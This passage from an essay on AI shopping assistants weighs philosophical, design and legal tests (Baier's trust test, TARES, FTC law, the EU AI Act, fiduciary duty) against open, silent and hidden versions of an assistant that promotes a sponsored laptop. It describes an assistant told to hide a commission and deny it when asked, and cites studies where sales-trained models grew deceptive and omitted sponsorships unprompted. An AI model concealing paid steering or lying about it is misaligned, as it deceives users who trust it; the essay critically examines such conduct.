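Susser and colleagues argue that the deeper harm is to autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices for reasons one can endorse. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a direct reply to them, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so any claim that autonomy was lost needs empirical evidence. The philosopher Sarah Buss similarly argues that manipulators usually leave their targets to make their own choices. The laptop shopper, for example, weighed some true facts and made up her mind.

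Massimo Renzo's view fits the shopper's case better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo thinks that manipulators use people's reasoning for their own ends rather than bypassing it. The operator needs the shopper to reason well enough to conclude from a laptop's warm description and place at the top of the list that it is the one to buy.

Other philosophers trace the wrong to something other than the manipulation itself. Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it infringes some other right, while Patricia Greenspan thinks it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. Noggle thinks strangers have no general agreement not to manipulate each other, but that such an agreement is implicit in friendship and any other relationship based on mutual trust and a wish to promote the other person's interests. This would explain why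 the same warm description of a product seems harmless in a manufacturer's leaflet but objectionable from an assistant that the shopper believes is working for her.

### Baier's test

Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) describes trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". People can't guard everything they care about, so they have to let others look after some of it. Someone who looks after a stamp collection, for example, can also steal from it. People also have to leave some decisions to whoever they trust, which makes it harder to tell when something has gone wrong. Baier thought the special danger in trusting was harm that one hasn't yet noticed.

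Baier (1997), in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, explained that trust doesn't have to begin with a voluntary act, and that people can trust without having imagined a betrayal. The shopper may have come to trust her assistant over months of using it for recipes and travel plans, without ever deciding to.

Baier proposed a test for whether a trust relationship is morally decent. It passes only if it would survive each side knowing what the other relies on to keep it going. For example, a patient may rely on her doctor's professional pride. If the doctor finds out, this will probably do no harm and may even make the doctor more conscientious. But if one side relies on threats or concealment, something is wrong with the relationship.

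The shopper follows the assistant's recommendations because she thinks it is working for her, and the operator's commission depends on that belief. If she learned that the operator was counting on it, she would probably start checking the recommendations or stop following them, and the operator would lose sales. Their relationship therefore fails the test, even if every laptop she buys is good.

An operator can pass the test and still make money, but not by relying on customers' false belief that the assistant is neutral. It might rely on customers coming back because their purchases turned out well, and it would lose nothing if they knew this. It could also charge every manufacturer the same fee, or take commissions that differ between manufacturers if customers know about them and still find the advice useful.

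How much an operator's sales depend on this belief is partly an empirical question. Most people in the book-shopping experiment who had kept their book still wanted it after learning about the sponsorship, but someone can keep a book and never trust the chatbot again. A better test would be whether people kept following its recommendations.

An operator that forbids its assistant to mention sponsors presumably expects to lose sales if users know about them. The ban isn't conclusive evidence of this, since companies also keep instructions secret so that competitors can't copy them. But the operator could keep the wording secret and still tell users that manufacturers pay it.

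Trust can also fail the test when the operator knows what the shopper is relying on. If she is relying on its fear of bad publicity, for example, the operator can limit itself to steering that she is unlikely to catch.

A relationship can pass the test and still not be a good one. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, no one deceives the buyer about the terms, but the terms are poor because on average she gains nothing from the advice.

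### The seller's defence

The operator can argue that the shopper is happy with her laptop and that it does what she needs. It can also point out that shops have always put the goods they most want to sell at eye level, and that any list of laptops has to start with one of them. It can add that a customer doesn't expect a shopkeeper to send her to a cheaper shop down the road, because merchants don't owe anyone neutral advice.

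Some philosophers would support this defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Arrington argued that advertising very rarely manipulates people or undermines their autonomy, and Michael Phillips gathered a large body of evidence that its critics vastly overestimate its power. Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad, since people use it all the time to put others at ease. Even Susser and colleagues allow that people might tolerate more outside influence when they shop than when they vote.

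The argument about lists is the weakest part of the defence. The encyclopedia counters a similar argument with the example of a crowded train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. A man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes can't excuse himself by pointing out that some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, some laptop has to come first in a list, but that doesn't justify putting one there for money. In addition, Phillips's evidence dates from 1997, when advertisements couldn't adapt to what a reader said she wanted.

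The shopper's satisfaction is a better argument, but it doesn't show that nothing was wrong. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms someone. Williams (2017), in *Freedom and Persuasion in the Attention Economy*, imagines a satnav that keeps taking its owner to the wrong place, and says nobody would put up with it. A steering assistant is more like a satnav that takes the shopper to the right address by way of a sponsor's petrol station, and she may never complain because she doesn't know there was a shorter route.

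Steering can also be wrong when the operator means well. *Baier's Hume* notes that Baier thought people could violate trust by taking charge of more than others had entrusted to them. One of her examples was a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. The parents might like the colour, but they had only asked the babysitter to look after the child. Similarly, the shopper asked for help finding a laptop that suited her, and didn't ask the operator to decide which manufacturer should get her money.

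Merchants don't owe customers neutral advice, but an adviser has a different role. In a shop, the customer decides what to compare, and she knows the salesperson wants a sale. When she asks an adviser, she lets the adviser make some of those decisions, such as which laptops to consider and which features matter, because she thinks the adviser will make them for her benefit. If a friend who knows about computers recommended a laptop and secretly collected $50 from the manufacturer, she would have good reason to feel betrayed, even if she liked the laptop.

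Baier (1994), in *The possibility of sustaining trust*, calls it uncontroversial that betraying trust one has encouraged is a grave moral wrong. "Grave" seems strong for steering a customer toward a laptop to earn a commission, but even a minor betrayal is a wrong of the same kind. Operators encourage trust when they present an assistant as being on the user's side, or let it build a record of good advice on other matters. An operator that never encouraged this trust has a better excuse, but not a complete one if it knows that customers trust the assistant by mistake and profits from that.

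The operator could reply that it will stop posing as an adviser. Suppose the assistant appears on the manufacturer's website, under the manufacturer's name, and begins by saying that its job is to sell the firm's laptops. The shopper relies on it to know the products and expects it to praise them, while the firm relies on her wanting a laptop and liking what she hears. Both could know all of this and nothing would change, so the relationship passes Baier's test. The firm's interest is also no longer hidden in Susser and colleagues' sense.

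This reply seems largely right. An agent that is openly selling something isn't passing off a sales pitch as independent advice, but it would still be wrong for it to lie about a rival's battery life or invent a shortage. On Klenk's account, the pitch may still be manipulative, though no more objectionable than much ordinary selling.

The role also has to be clear to the customer, which is harder with a general assistant that she already relies on for other things. An operator that makes the role clear loses any extra sales from customers who thought they were getting neutral advice.

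### Whether software can manipulate

When an operator instructs an assistant to favour one laptop, it hardly matters whether the assistant has intentions, because the operator intended the steering and used the assistant to do it. It is harder to say who manipulated the user if an assistant learns to mislead without being told to. In El and Zou's experiment, training on sales made models more deceptive despite instructions to stay truthful.

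If a company trained its assistant like this without foreseeing the result, neither Noggle nor Susser and colleagues would call it manipulation. Noggle requires an intention to lead someone astray, and Susser and colleagues require that someone intended the influence to be hidden. Susser and colleagues' requirement is also a problem in Wu and colleagues' flight-booking experiments, where the models often left out the sponsorship without being told to, and the customer knew no more than if someone had planned the omission.

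People can apparently manipulate others without consciously planning to. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, and makes them feel guilty without consciously meaning to. But Joan presumably has unconscious feelings and motives, and it is unclear whether software has anything similar.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several solutions philosophers have proposed to this problem, such as dropping the requirement of intention or saying that software manipulates only in a looser sense. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* focuses on whether an influence is accidental. If a model learned to exaggerate because exaggeration won sales, the exaggeration is not accidental, even if nobody wanted it.

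Klenk's account applies more directly to the company. The company wanted sales and rewarded whatever produced them, whether or not it showed customers a reason to buy. Its instruction to stay truthful shows some concern for customers, but the training rewarded sales whether or not the agent's claims were true.

Klenk also suggests that machines may be unable to influence people without manipulating them. Klenk argues that most AI systems can't understand causes, let alone reasons, and so can't aim to reveal them. This argument is outdated, since current models can explain in detail why a laptop suits a buyer. It is also hard to reconcile with Klenk's definition, in which a manipulator must aim to get someone to do something. If software has no aims, it can't meet that condition. If a sales-trained assistant aims at sales in some loose sense, then an assistant trained to help people compare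 products could aim to show them reasons in the same sense.

It may be more useful to ask whether the makers took enough care, as the encyclopedia also suggests. That question doesn't require deciding what, if anything, goes on in the software's mind. A company that tested its assistant for exaggeration and missed a rare case is less to blame than one that never tested for it. If a company learns from an audit that its assistant exaggerates, and doesn't fix it because sales are good, it is relying on customers not finding out. It then fails Baier's test, whatever it intended when it trained the model.

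## Ethical and legal tests for acceptable persuasion

Philosophers haven't agreed on what manipulation is, but a designer launching a shopping assistant, or an official handling a complaint about one, must still decide whether its persuasion is acceptable. Technologists, advertising scholars and legislators have proposed more practical tests. These conflict in places, and the simplest way to see where is to apply them all to one agent.

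In the earlier example, the laptop shopper's assistant lists the commission-paying laptop first and praises it without saying anything false about any laptop. Suppose also that the operator presents the assistant as a helper that finds whatever suits the user, and that an equally suitable laptop costs $30 less.

In the open version, the assistant explains at the start that some manufacturers pay for promotion, and it labels their products "Sponsored". In the silent version, it promotes the laptop in the same way but never mentions the payment. In the hidden version, the assistant is told to conceal the payment, so it tones down its praise to avoid suspicion and denies the payment if a user asks. The book-shopping experiment had a rough equivalent of each version.

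### Eight principles for designers

In *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999) began by imagining home financial software whose makers had arranged with certain companies to "push" their stocks. They thought this differed morally from a stockbroker recommending whichever stocks earn a bonus commission. The motive is the same, so the difference must lie in the methods. People expect some dishonesty from a salesperson and have some instinct for spotting it, but they don't expect it from a machine. The software also can't share the blame as a stockbroker can, so responsibility falls on the people who make it and buy it.

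They proposed eight principles:

1. The intended outcome must not be one that would be unethical without the technology.
2. The motives must not be ones that would be unethical behind more traditional persuasion.
3. The creators must take responsibility for all reasonably predictable outcomes.
4. The creators must make sure the technology respects users' privacy at least as much as they respect their own.
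5. Technology that passes personal information to a third party needs close scrutiny.
6. The creators should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless this would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal.
7. The technology must not misinform people in order to persuade them.
8. The creators should never try to persuade people to do something that they themselves would not consent to be persuaded to do.

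Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander suggested treating violations of these principles as risk factors, so that the more principles a design violates, the more likely it is to be unethical. This makes the list useful for spotting problems early, but not for deciding whether an agent that violates only one or two principles is unethical.

They called the last principle the golden rule. It covers what people are persuaded to do but not how they are persuaded, which is the only difference between the three versions. An operator who would happily buy the sponsored laptop can therefore satisfy the rule in all three, since most people would consent to be persuaded to buy a good laptop.

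Their argument for the rule supports a stricter rule. It uses John Rawls's idea of choosing rules without knowing who one will turn out to be. Someone who might be either the operator or one of its million customers would probably accept labelled advertising, since it can pay for a free service. She would have little reason to accept secret commissions, because she would almost certainly be a customer and might then pay $30 extra without knowing why.

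The disclosure principle deals with the method directly, but it makes an exception when disclosure would undermine an ethical goal. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander were thinking of persuasion that does people good and might stop working if they knew how it worked. A seller could try to use the same exception by arguing that selling good laptops is an ethical goal and that disclosure would reduce its sales.

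Telling people about the commission doesn't undermine the goal of helping them find a suitable laptop, because the laptop suits them just as well afterwards. Disclosure threatens only the goal of selling them this laptop instead of the cheaper one. The seller can't assume that this goal is still ethical when it depends on secrecy, because that is the point in dispute.

A better argument for the seller is that commissions keep the assistant free, and that with fewer sales it could help fewer people. But if labels hardly affect sales, disclosure doesn't significantly undermine the seller's goal, and the exception doesn't apply. If labels cut sales sharply, many customers were buying only because they didn't know about the payment, which makes the goal much harder to call ethical.

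A more general weakness of the exception is that the people who want to keep the secret also decide whether their goal is good enough. Outsiders can't review that decision if they don't know there is a secret.

The ban on misinforming people has no exception for good causes. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander applied it even to a bathroom scale that tries to make an eating disorder less likely by telling a teenage girl she weighs less than she does. The hidden version of the assistant breaks this principle when it denies being paid. The silent version breaks it only if misinforming includes creating a false impression without saying anything false.

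### Guidelines from discourse ethics

Spahn (2011), in *Moralische Maschinen?*, derived guidelines for persuasive technology from discourse ethics, a theory that Jürgen Habermas and others based on the norms people rely on when they try to convince each other. Habermas held that anyone who communicates implicitly claims that the message is comprehensible and true, that the speaker is sincere, and that the message is appropriate in the situation. Spahn argued that persuasive technology communicates with its users, at least minimally, so its designers should meet the same four standards.

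On this view, truth comes before effectiveness, so it would be wrong to build an electricity meter that exaggerated a household's consumption, even if it saved more energy. Sincerity is harder to apply to a machine, so Spahn applied it to the designer, the manufacturer or whoever uses the machine to persuade. Users have to be able to trust that the persuasion is in their interest. Spahn wrote that technology raises ethical questions if, for example, it persuades customers to buy the most expensive products possible.

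The silent and hidden versions of the assistant are insincere in this sense. The open version is harder to classify, because the operator is honest about the payment but the assistant's warmth still doesn't reflect a judgement about which laptop is best for the user.

Spahn admitted that appropriateness is the hardest standard to apply. A designer can leave people free to decide, try to persuade them, or force them, and the right choice depends on so many circumstances that no general rule will cover every case. Designers therefore need other ethical principles too.

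In *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology*, Nickel and Spahn looked at whether users can respond to the technology. In symmetrical communication, each side can weigh the other's reasons, object to them and perhaps change the other's mind. Most of the devices Nickel and Spahn had in mind, such as a seat belt warning light, communicated in only one direction. They recommended designing technology that could adapt to its users' values.

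A chatbot seems to do this. If the shopper says a laptop is too heavy, it will suggest a lighter one. But she cannot argue it out of favouring the sponsor, because the operator has already decided that it will. A conversation can therefore feel symmetrical when its outcome is partly fixed. Spahn also suggested that users should always be able to switch off a technology's persuasive features. A setting that turned off paid promotion would make the open version much easier to defend.

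Linder (2014), in *Are Persuasive Technologies Really Able to Communicate?*, objected that discourse ethics suits only a few kinds of persuasion, because most persuasive technology doesn't offer reasons or arguments. This objection applies less to chatbots, which can give reasons to buy a laptop, but it still applies to the order of a list, which can influence a shopper without giving her a reason she could discuss.

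### A test for advertisers

Taken strictly, discourse ethics would condemn a great deal of ordinary selling, since most sellers want a sale more than they want agreement. Baker and Martinson (2001), in *The TARES Test*, wrote for people who persuade for a living, and accepted that an advertiser may want to increase sales. Their test is named after its five principles:

- **Truthfulness** of the message, which must not deceive people even with true statements.
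- **Authenticity** of the persuader, who should sincerely believe in the product and be willing to recommend it to people they love.
- **Respect** for the person being persuaded, whose interests come before the persuader's narrow self-interest.
- **Equity** of the appeal, meaning that the persuader doesn't exploit an advantage in knowledge or experience.
- **Social responsibility** for the common good.

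One of their examples shows how a true statement can deceive. Advertisements for Profile bread implied that it could help people lose weight because it had fewer calories than other breads. Each slice had fewer calories only because it was thinner, and ounce for ounce the bread had the same number. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the company to correct the false impression.

The silent version of the assistant fails in much the same way. Baker and Martinson provide a checklist of questions for each principle, and several apply directly to this case, including whether people will feel deceived if they later learn the whole truth and whether they "know that they are being persuaded rather than informed".

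The open version does better on truthfulness but may fail other tests. An operator that will promote whichever manufacturer pays can hardly believe sincerely in every product. An AI model also knows far more about laptops than most shoppers do, and equity requires the persuader to make up for this gap. Baker and Martinson don't explain how much the persuader must do. A label might be enough, or the assistant might also have to mention the laptop that costs $30 less.

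This vagueness matters because the advertiser fills in the checklist. The five principles are also prima facie duties, so each one holds unless another outweighs it, and Baker and Martinson let the persuader judge such conflicts. But the operator of the silent version can't use this as an excuse, because mentioning the commission wouldn't conflict with any of the other four principles.

### The publicity test

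Baker and Martinson used the philosopher Sissela Bok's publicity test to keep persuaders from judging themselves too leniently. Bok thought that people can usually satisfy their own conscience or an imaginary onlooker they choose. Her test requires them to be willing to justify their actions to reasonable people who represent the public.

Baker and Martinson applied this to an advertisement that compared a car's quietness to a glider's. Gliders are noisy in flight, but few people have been in one. They concluded that a reasonable person would probably think the advertiser was using a literal truth to manipulate buyers, so the advertisement fails.

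To defend the silent version, the operator would have to explain to its customers that it didn't mention the commission because some of them would have bought the cheaper laptop if they had known. It is hard to imagine a reasonable customer accepting this. The open version is easier to defend, since the operator can say that the payments keep the assistant free and that the labels show where they apply.

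The test doesn't require telling people everything at the time. In a medical trial, patients may not know whether they are getting the drug or a placebo, but they agree to this beforehand and can understand why it is necessary. An operator could similarly announce that some recommendations are paid without marking which ones. That would be better than saying nothing, but customers would want to know why it couldn't label each paid one, and there doesn't seem to be a good answer.

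The main weakness of this test is that the audience is usually hypothetical, so an operator can imagine a sympathetic one. The operator could instead show the actual instructions to a few hundred users and ask whether they object. This would cost very little compared with building the assistant, but a company with something to hide is unlikely to do it voluntarily.

### Deception and unfairness in American law

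Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and AI products are not exempt. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It is material if it is likely to affect what the consumer does. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone lost money.

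Because omissions count, an operator that doesn't disclose its commission can't defend itself by saying that everything the assistant said was true. It might argue that the commission wasn't material, citing evidence that many people still choose a sponsored product after seeing a label. But its silence suggests that it expects the payment to matter to some customers.

FTC attorney Michael Atleson applied the law to chatbots in *The Luring Test*, a 2023 post on the agency's business blog. He warned that people could easily believe a chatbot understood them and was on their side, and that companies might exploit this "unearned human trust". He told companies that people should know if an AI product's response is steering them to a particular product because of a commercial relationship, a situation much like the laptop shopper's.

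The post no longer carries much weight as a statement of FTC policy. It was staff guidance and never had the force of law. Under the Trump administration, the FTC removed more than 300 blog posts from its website, most of them from the Biden years, according to Gizmodo's *Trump’s FTC Deletes Blogs Critical of Amazon and Microsoft*. New York University hosts a copy of Atleson's post. Section 5 still prohibits deception, so operators would be unwise to take comfort from the deletions.

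The FTC has since made a similar argument for a different purpose. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warned that a company may deceive consumers if it steers an AI system's output contrary to their reasonable expectations. According to a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies have spent years marketing their products as tools that give the best answer they can, so users who get something else without being told may have been misled.

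PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the proposal targets undisclosed ideological objectives rather than shopping, and in particular a Colorado law that the FTC thinks could force companies to pursue such objectives. It was still only a proposal when the agency invited comments on it in July 2026. But the reasoning applies at least as well to commissions. If users expect the best answer, they are misled just as much when the assistant departs from it for a manufacturer's money as when it does so for a political aim.

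There are few direct precedents. In comments that the think tank TechFreedom published, Sayyed (2026) agreed that Section 5 covers AI and cited recent FTC actions against companies such as DoNotPay and Evolv Technologies. Those cases concerned false claims about how well a product worked, which are easier to prove than bias in a product's recommendations.

The deception standard also depends on what consumers expect, which can change. If paid recommendations become so common that every reasonable shopper assumes them, not disclosing them may no longer mislead anyone. The silent version could then become lawful even if its advice didn't improve. For now, the open version is probably lawful if shoppers notice and understand its labels. They might not, since most people in the labelled book chat reported no bias.

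A practice can also be unfair without being deceptive. Atleson explained that an unfair practice must cause a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A $30 loss is small, but the FTC can treat small losses as substantial when they affect many people. Buyers can't easily avoid a cost they don't know about, so the silent and hidden versions are more vulnerable to an unfairness claim than the open one. An operator could reply that commissions pay for a free service worth far more than $30 a year.

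### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative AI systems. The ban covers companies that sell, supply or use such systems. To prove a violation, a regulator must also establish each of the ban's other elements.

The test covers only systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The hidden version fits best, because the operator told the assistant to conceal the payment and deny it. The silent version is arguable, and the open version probably doesn't qualify. It is less clear how "purposefully" applies to a model that learned to mislead people because doing so won sales.

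The technique must also have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Either is enough, so an operator can't defend itself by saying it never meant to distort anything. Not disclosing the commission leaves the shopper less informed, but a court would have to decide whether it "appreciably" impairs her ability to make an informed decision when she still has accurate facts about every laptop.

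Next, the technique must cause a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken. An experiment can provide some evidence of this. In the silent version of the book chat, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% in the neutral chat. Among those who chose one, the share who would not have done so without the persuasion is at least

(61.2 − 26.8) / 61.2 ≈ 56%

So a randomly chosen buyer was more likely than not to have bought because of the persuasion. The same calculation for the hidden version gives

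(40.7 − 26.8) / 40.7 ≈ 34%

This is only a minimum, but it doesn't show that any particular buyer was probably affected. It is therefore harder to prove that a more restrained assistant influenced a given buyer, and such an assistant is also harder to notice.

Finally, the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Act's preamble counts serious financial damage, including harm that builds up over time, and doesn't require the operator to have intended the harm. Paying $30 too much for a good laptop almost certainly wouldn't qualify. Paying $700 too much for a flight might if the traveller was poor, and a payday loan she couldn't repay would be a stronger case. So the same instruction to the same assistant could be legal or illegal depending on the sponsor.

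The ban's high threshold is understandable because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The preamble also states that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not manipulative in themselves. But the threshold means that all three versions of the laptop assistant probably fall outside the ban.

Older European consumer law is stricter about this case. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits a business from failing to make its commercial intent clear when this is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision she would not otherwise have made, even if it causes no significant harm. It also bans outright showing consumers search results without clearly disclosing that someone paid for a higher ranking. A lawyer could dispute whether a chatbot's answer is a search result, but the general rule on hidden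 commercial intent would probably still cover the undisclosed version.

*Algorithmic seduction*, a 2026 paper on AI and consumer nudging, argues that existing rules pay too little attention to the psychology of influence. It proposes judging persuasive AI by whether people keep the capacities they need to choose for themselves, such as self-control. This test might identify an agent that pitches to shoppers when they are tired or upset, even if it is labeled. But to use it as a legal test, a regulator would need a way to measure those capacities during a conversation.

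### Treating the assistant as the shopper's agent

In the law of agency, someone who acts on another person's behalf generally owes that person loyalty. A buyer's estate agent, for example, can't secretly work for the seller as well, because the buyer wants a low price and the seller a high one. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, propose that AI agents should owe users the same fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in their interest. An assistant that books a holiday would have to find the cheapest flight that meets the traveller's criteria, whatever commission another airline offered.

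This requires much more than honesty. Traditionally, an agent who takes a secret commission must hand it over to the client, even if the client lost nothing. If courts applied that rule to the laptop assistant, the shopper wouldn't need to prove that the sponsored laptop was worse, or that she would have bought another one. The operator would also lose its reason to steer her, since it couldn't keep the money.

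Owens and Law, who work at the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, expect companies to object that AI is too complex for anyone to guarantee its loyalty. They answer that a company has reason not to deploy an agent if it can't ensure that the agent acts in good faith. Their answer seems right for deliberate promotion, since an operator can know that it has accepted a commission without understanding a neural network. It is harder to apply to a preference that a model picked up in training without anyone knowing.

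Some of their evidence is weak. They cite Walmart's chief executive, who said that shoppers who used the company's assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35% more than those who didn't. People planning a big shop may be more likely to ask for help, so the figure doesn't show how much Sparky persuaded anyone to spend.

The proposal also leaves open when the duty would begin. A user who authorises an agent to spend her money has clearly asked it to act for her. A user who asks an assistant for a suggestion may not have, and a customer who talks to Sparky in Walmart's own app should probably expect it to work for Walmart. If the duty covered only agents that complete purchases, an operator could avoid it by having the assistant recommend a laptop and leaving the shopper to click "buy".

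Defining the user's interest would also take some work. "The cheapest flight that fits" is clear enough, but laptops differ in many ways, and a court often couldn't say which one a loyal adviser would have chosen. Prohibiting the conflict of interest would be more practical than judging each recommendation.

Even the duty of loyalty usually allows a conflict of interest if the client gives informed consent. The open version could satisfy the duty this way, but a small "Sponsored" label probably wouldn't be enough. The user would need to understand that the assistant may recommend a laptop when an equally good one costs less, and to agree to that.

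### The three versions compared

The verdicts below assume that the laptop is good, that the loss is $30, and that the operator presents the assistant as working for the user. The legal verdicts are predictions about what a court or regulator would decide.

| Test | Open | Silent | Hidden | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden rule | Passes | Passes | Passes | Whether the operator would willingly buy the laptop |
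| Disclosure principle | Passes | Fails | Fails | Whether secrecy serves an ethical goal |
| Discourse ethics | Doubtful | Fails | Fails | What the operator is trying to achieve |
| TARES | Doubtful | Fails | Fails | What the operator believes and leaves out |
| Publicity test | Passes | Fails | Fails | What informed customers would accept |
| Baier's test | Passes, if users understand the labels | Fails | Fails | Whether trust would survive the truth |
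| US law on deception | Probably lawful | Probably unlawful | Almost certainly unlawful | What reasonable consumers expect |
| US law on unfairness | Probably lawful | Arguable | Arguable | Total losses, and whether buyers could avoid them |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Lawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Whether the harm is significant |
| EU consumer law | Lawful, if labels are clear | Probably unlawful | Almost certainly unlawful | Whether commercial intent is clear |
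| Proposed fiduciary duty | Breach, unless users give informed consent | Breach | Breach | Whether there is a conflict of interest |

The tests disagree most about the open version, in which the operator labels its sponsored products, because some tests require only honesty and others also require loyalty. The label discloses the payment, which satisfies the disclosure principle and probably the law on deception. But the assistant still recommends the laptop that costs $30 more, which a loyal adviser wouldn't do. How much loyalty the operator owes depends largely on whether it presented the assistant as an adviser or a seller.

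Tests based on honesty also rank the versions differently from tests based on harm. Suppose a million people ask about laptops, and the assistant moves them at the same rates as in the book-shopping experiment, measured against the neutral chat. The total overpayment would be about

- 28.7% × 1,000,000 × $30 ≈ $8.6 million for the open version
- 34.4% × 1,000,000 × $30 ≈ $10.3 million for the silent version
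- 13.9% × 1,000,000 × $30 ≈ $4.2 million for the hidden version

These figures are only an illustration, since books and laptops may differ. They show that the most dishonest version could cost shoppers the least, because the assistant has to hold back to avoid suspicion. A regulator that cared only about money would pursue the silent version first and might pursue the open version before the hidden one. That order would be strange, since people who read the open version's labels had a chance to protect themselves. But it suggests that labels alone may leave most of the financial harm in place.

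Baier's test and Bok's publicity test agree in all three columns of the table, but they can give different results in other cases. Baier's test is whether people would in fact go on trusting, and Bok's is whether the operator could justify itself to them. If users learned about the commissions and carried on as before, their trust would have survived and the operator would pass Baier's test, but it would fail Bok's because it had no good argument for the secrecy. Users are quite likely to carry on if they find the assistant useful and can't easily replace it.

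Hardly any of the tests distinguish the silent version from the hidden one. The clearest difference is the hidden assistant's denial, which is a lie and breaks the ban on misinforming people. The instruction to conceal the payment would also give a regulator valuable evidence. An operator with good legal advice would therefore choose the silent version, which would also sell more laptops if the results of the book-shopping experiment carry over.

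### Who has the facts

A shopper who gets the silent or hidden version can't apply most of these tests, including those that depend on what customers like her would accept, because she doesn't know there is a commission. She could report an objection in a survey or to a regulator only after finding out about it. The open version discloses the commission, but not necessarily its size or the existence of a cheaper laptop that would suit her equally well.

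The operator knows about the payment and the instructions, so it could apply the ethical tests before launch, but it has the least reason to because a failed test would cost it money. It may also not know how much the assistant influences people unless it runs an experiment comparing the assistant with a neutral version, and it may prefer not to run one.

Regulators can demand contracts, instructions and internal messages, which would often be enough to show that an operator concealed a payment. Where the law requires proof of cause and harm, they would also need a comparison with neutral advice.

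Proving a breach of fiduciary duty requires the fewest of these facts, because a secret commission is a breach even if no one can prove that the advice was bad. A regulator could check compliance largely from the operator's accounts, but someone would have to inspect them, and payments can be less obvious than a commission, such as a discount on computing power or a favourable deal on another product.
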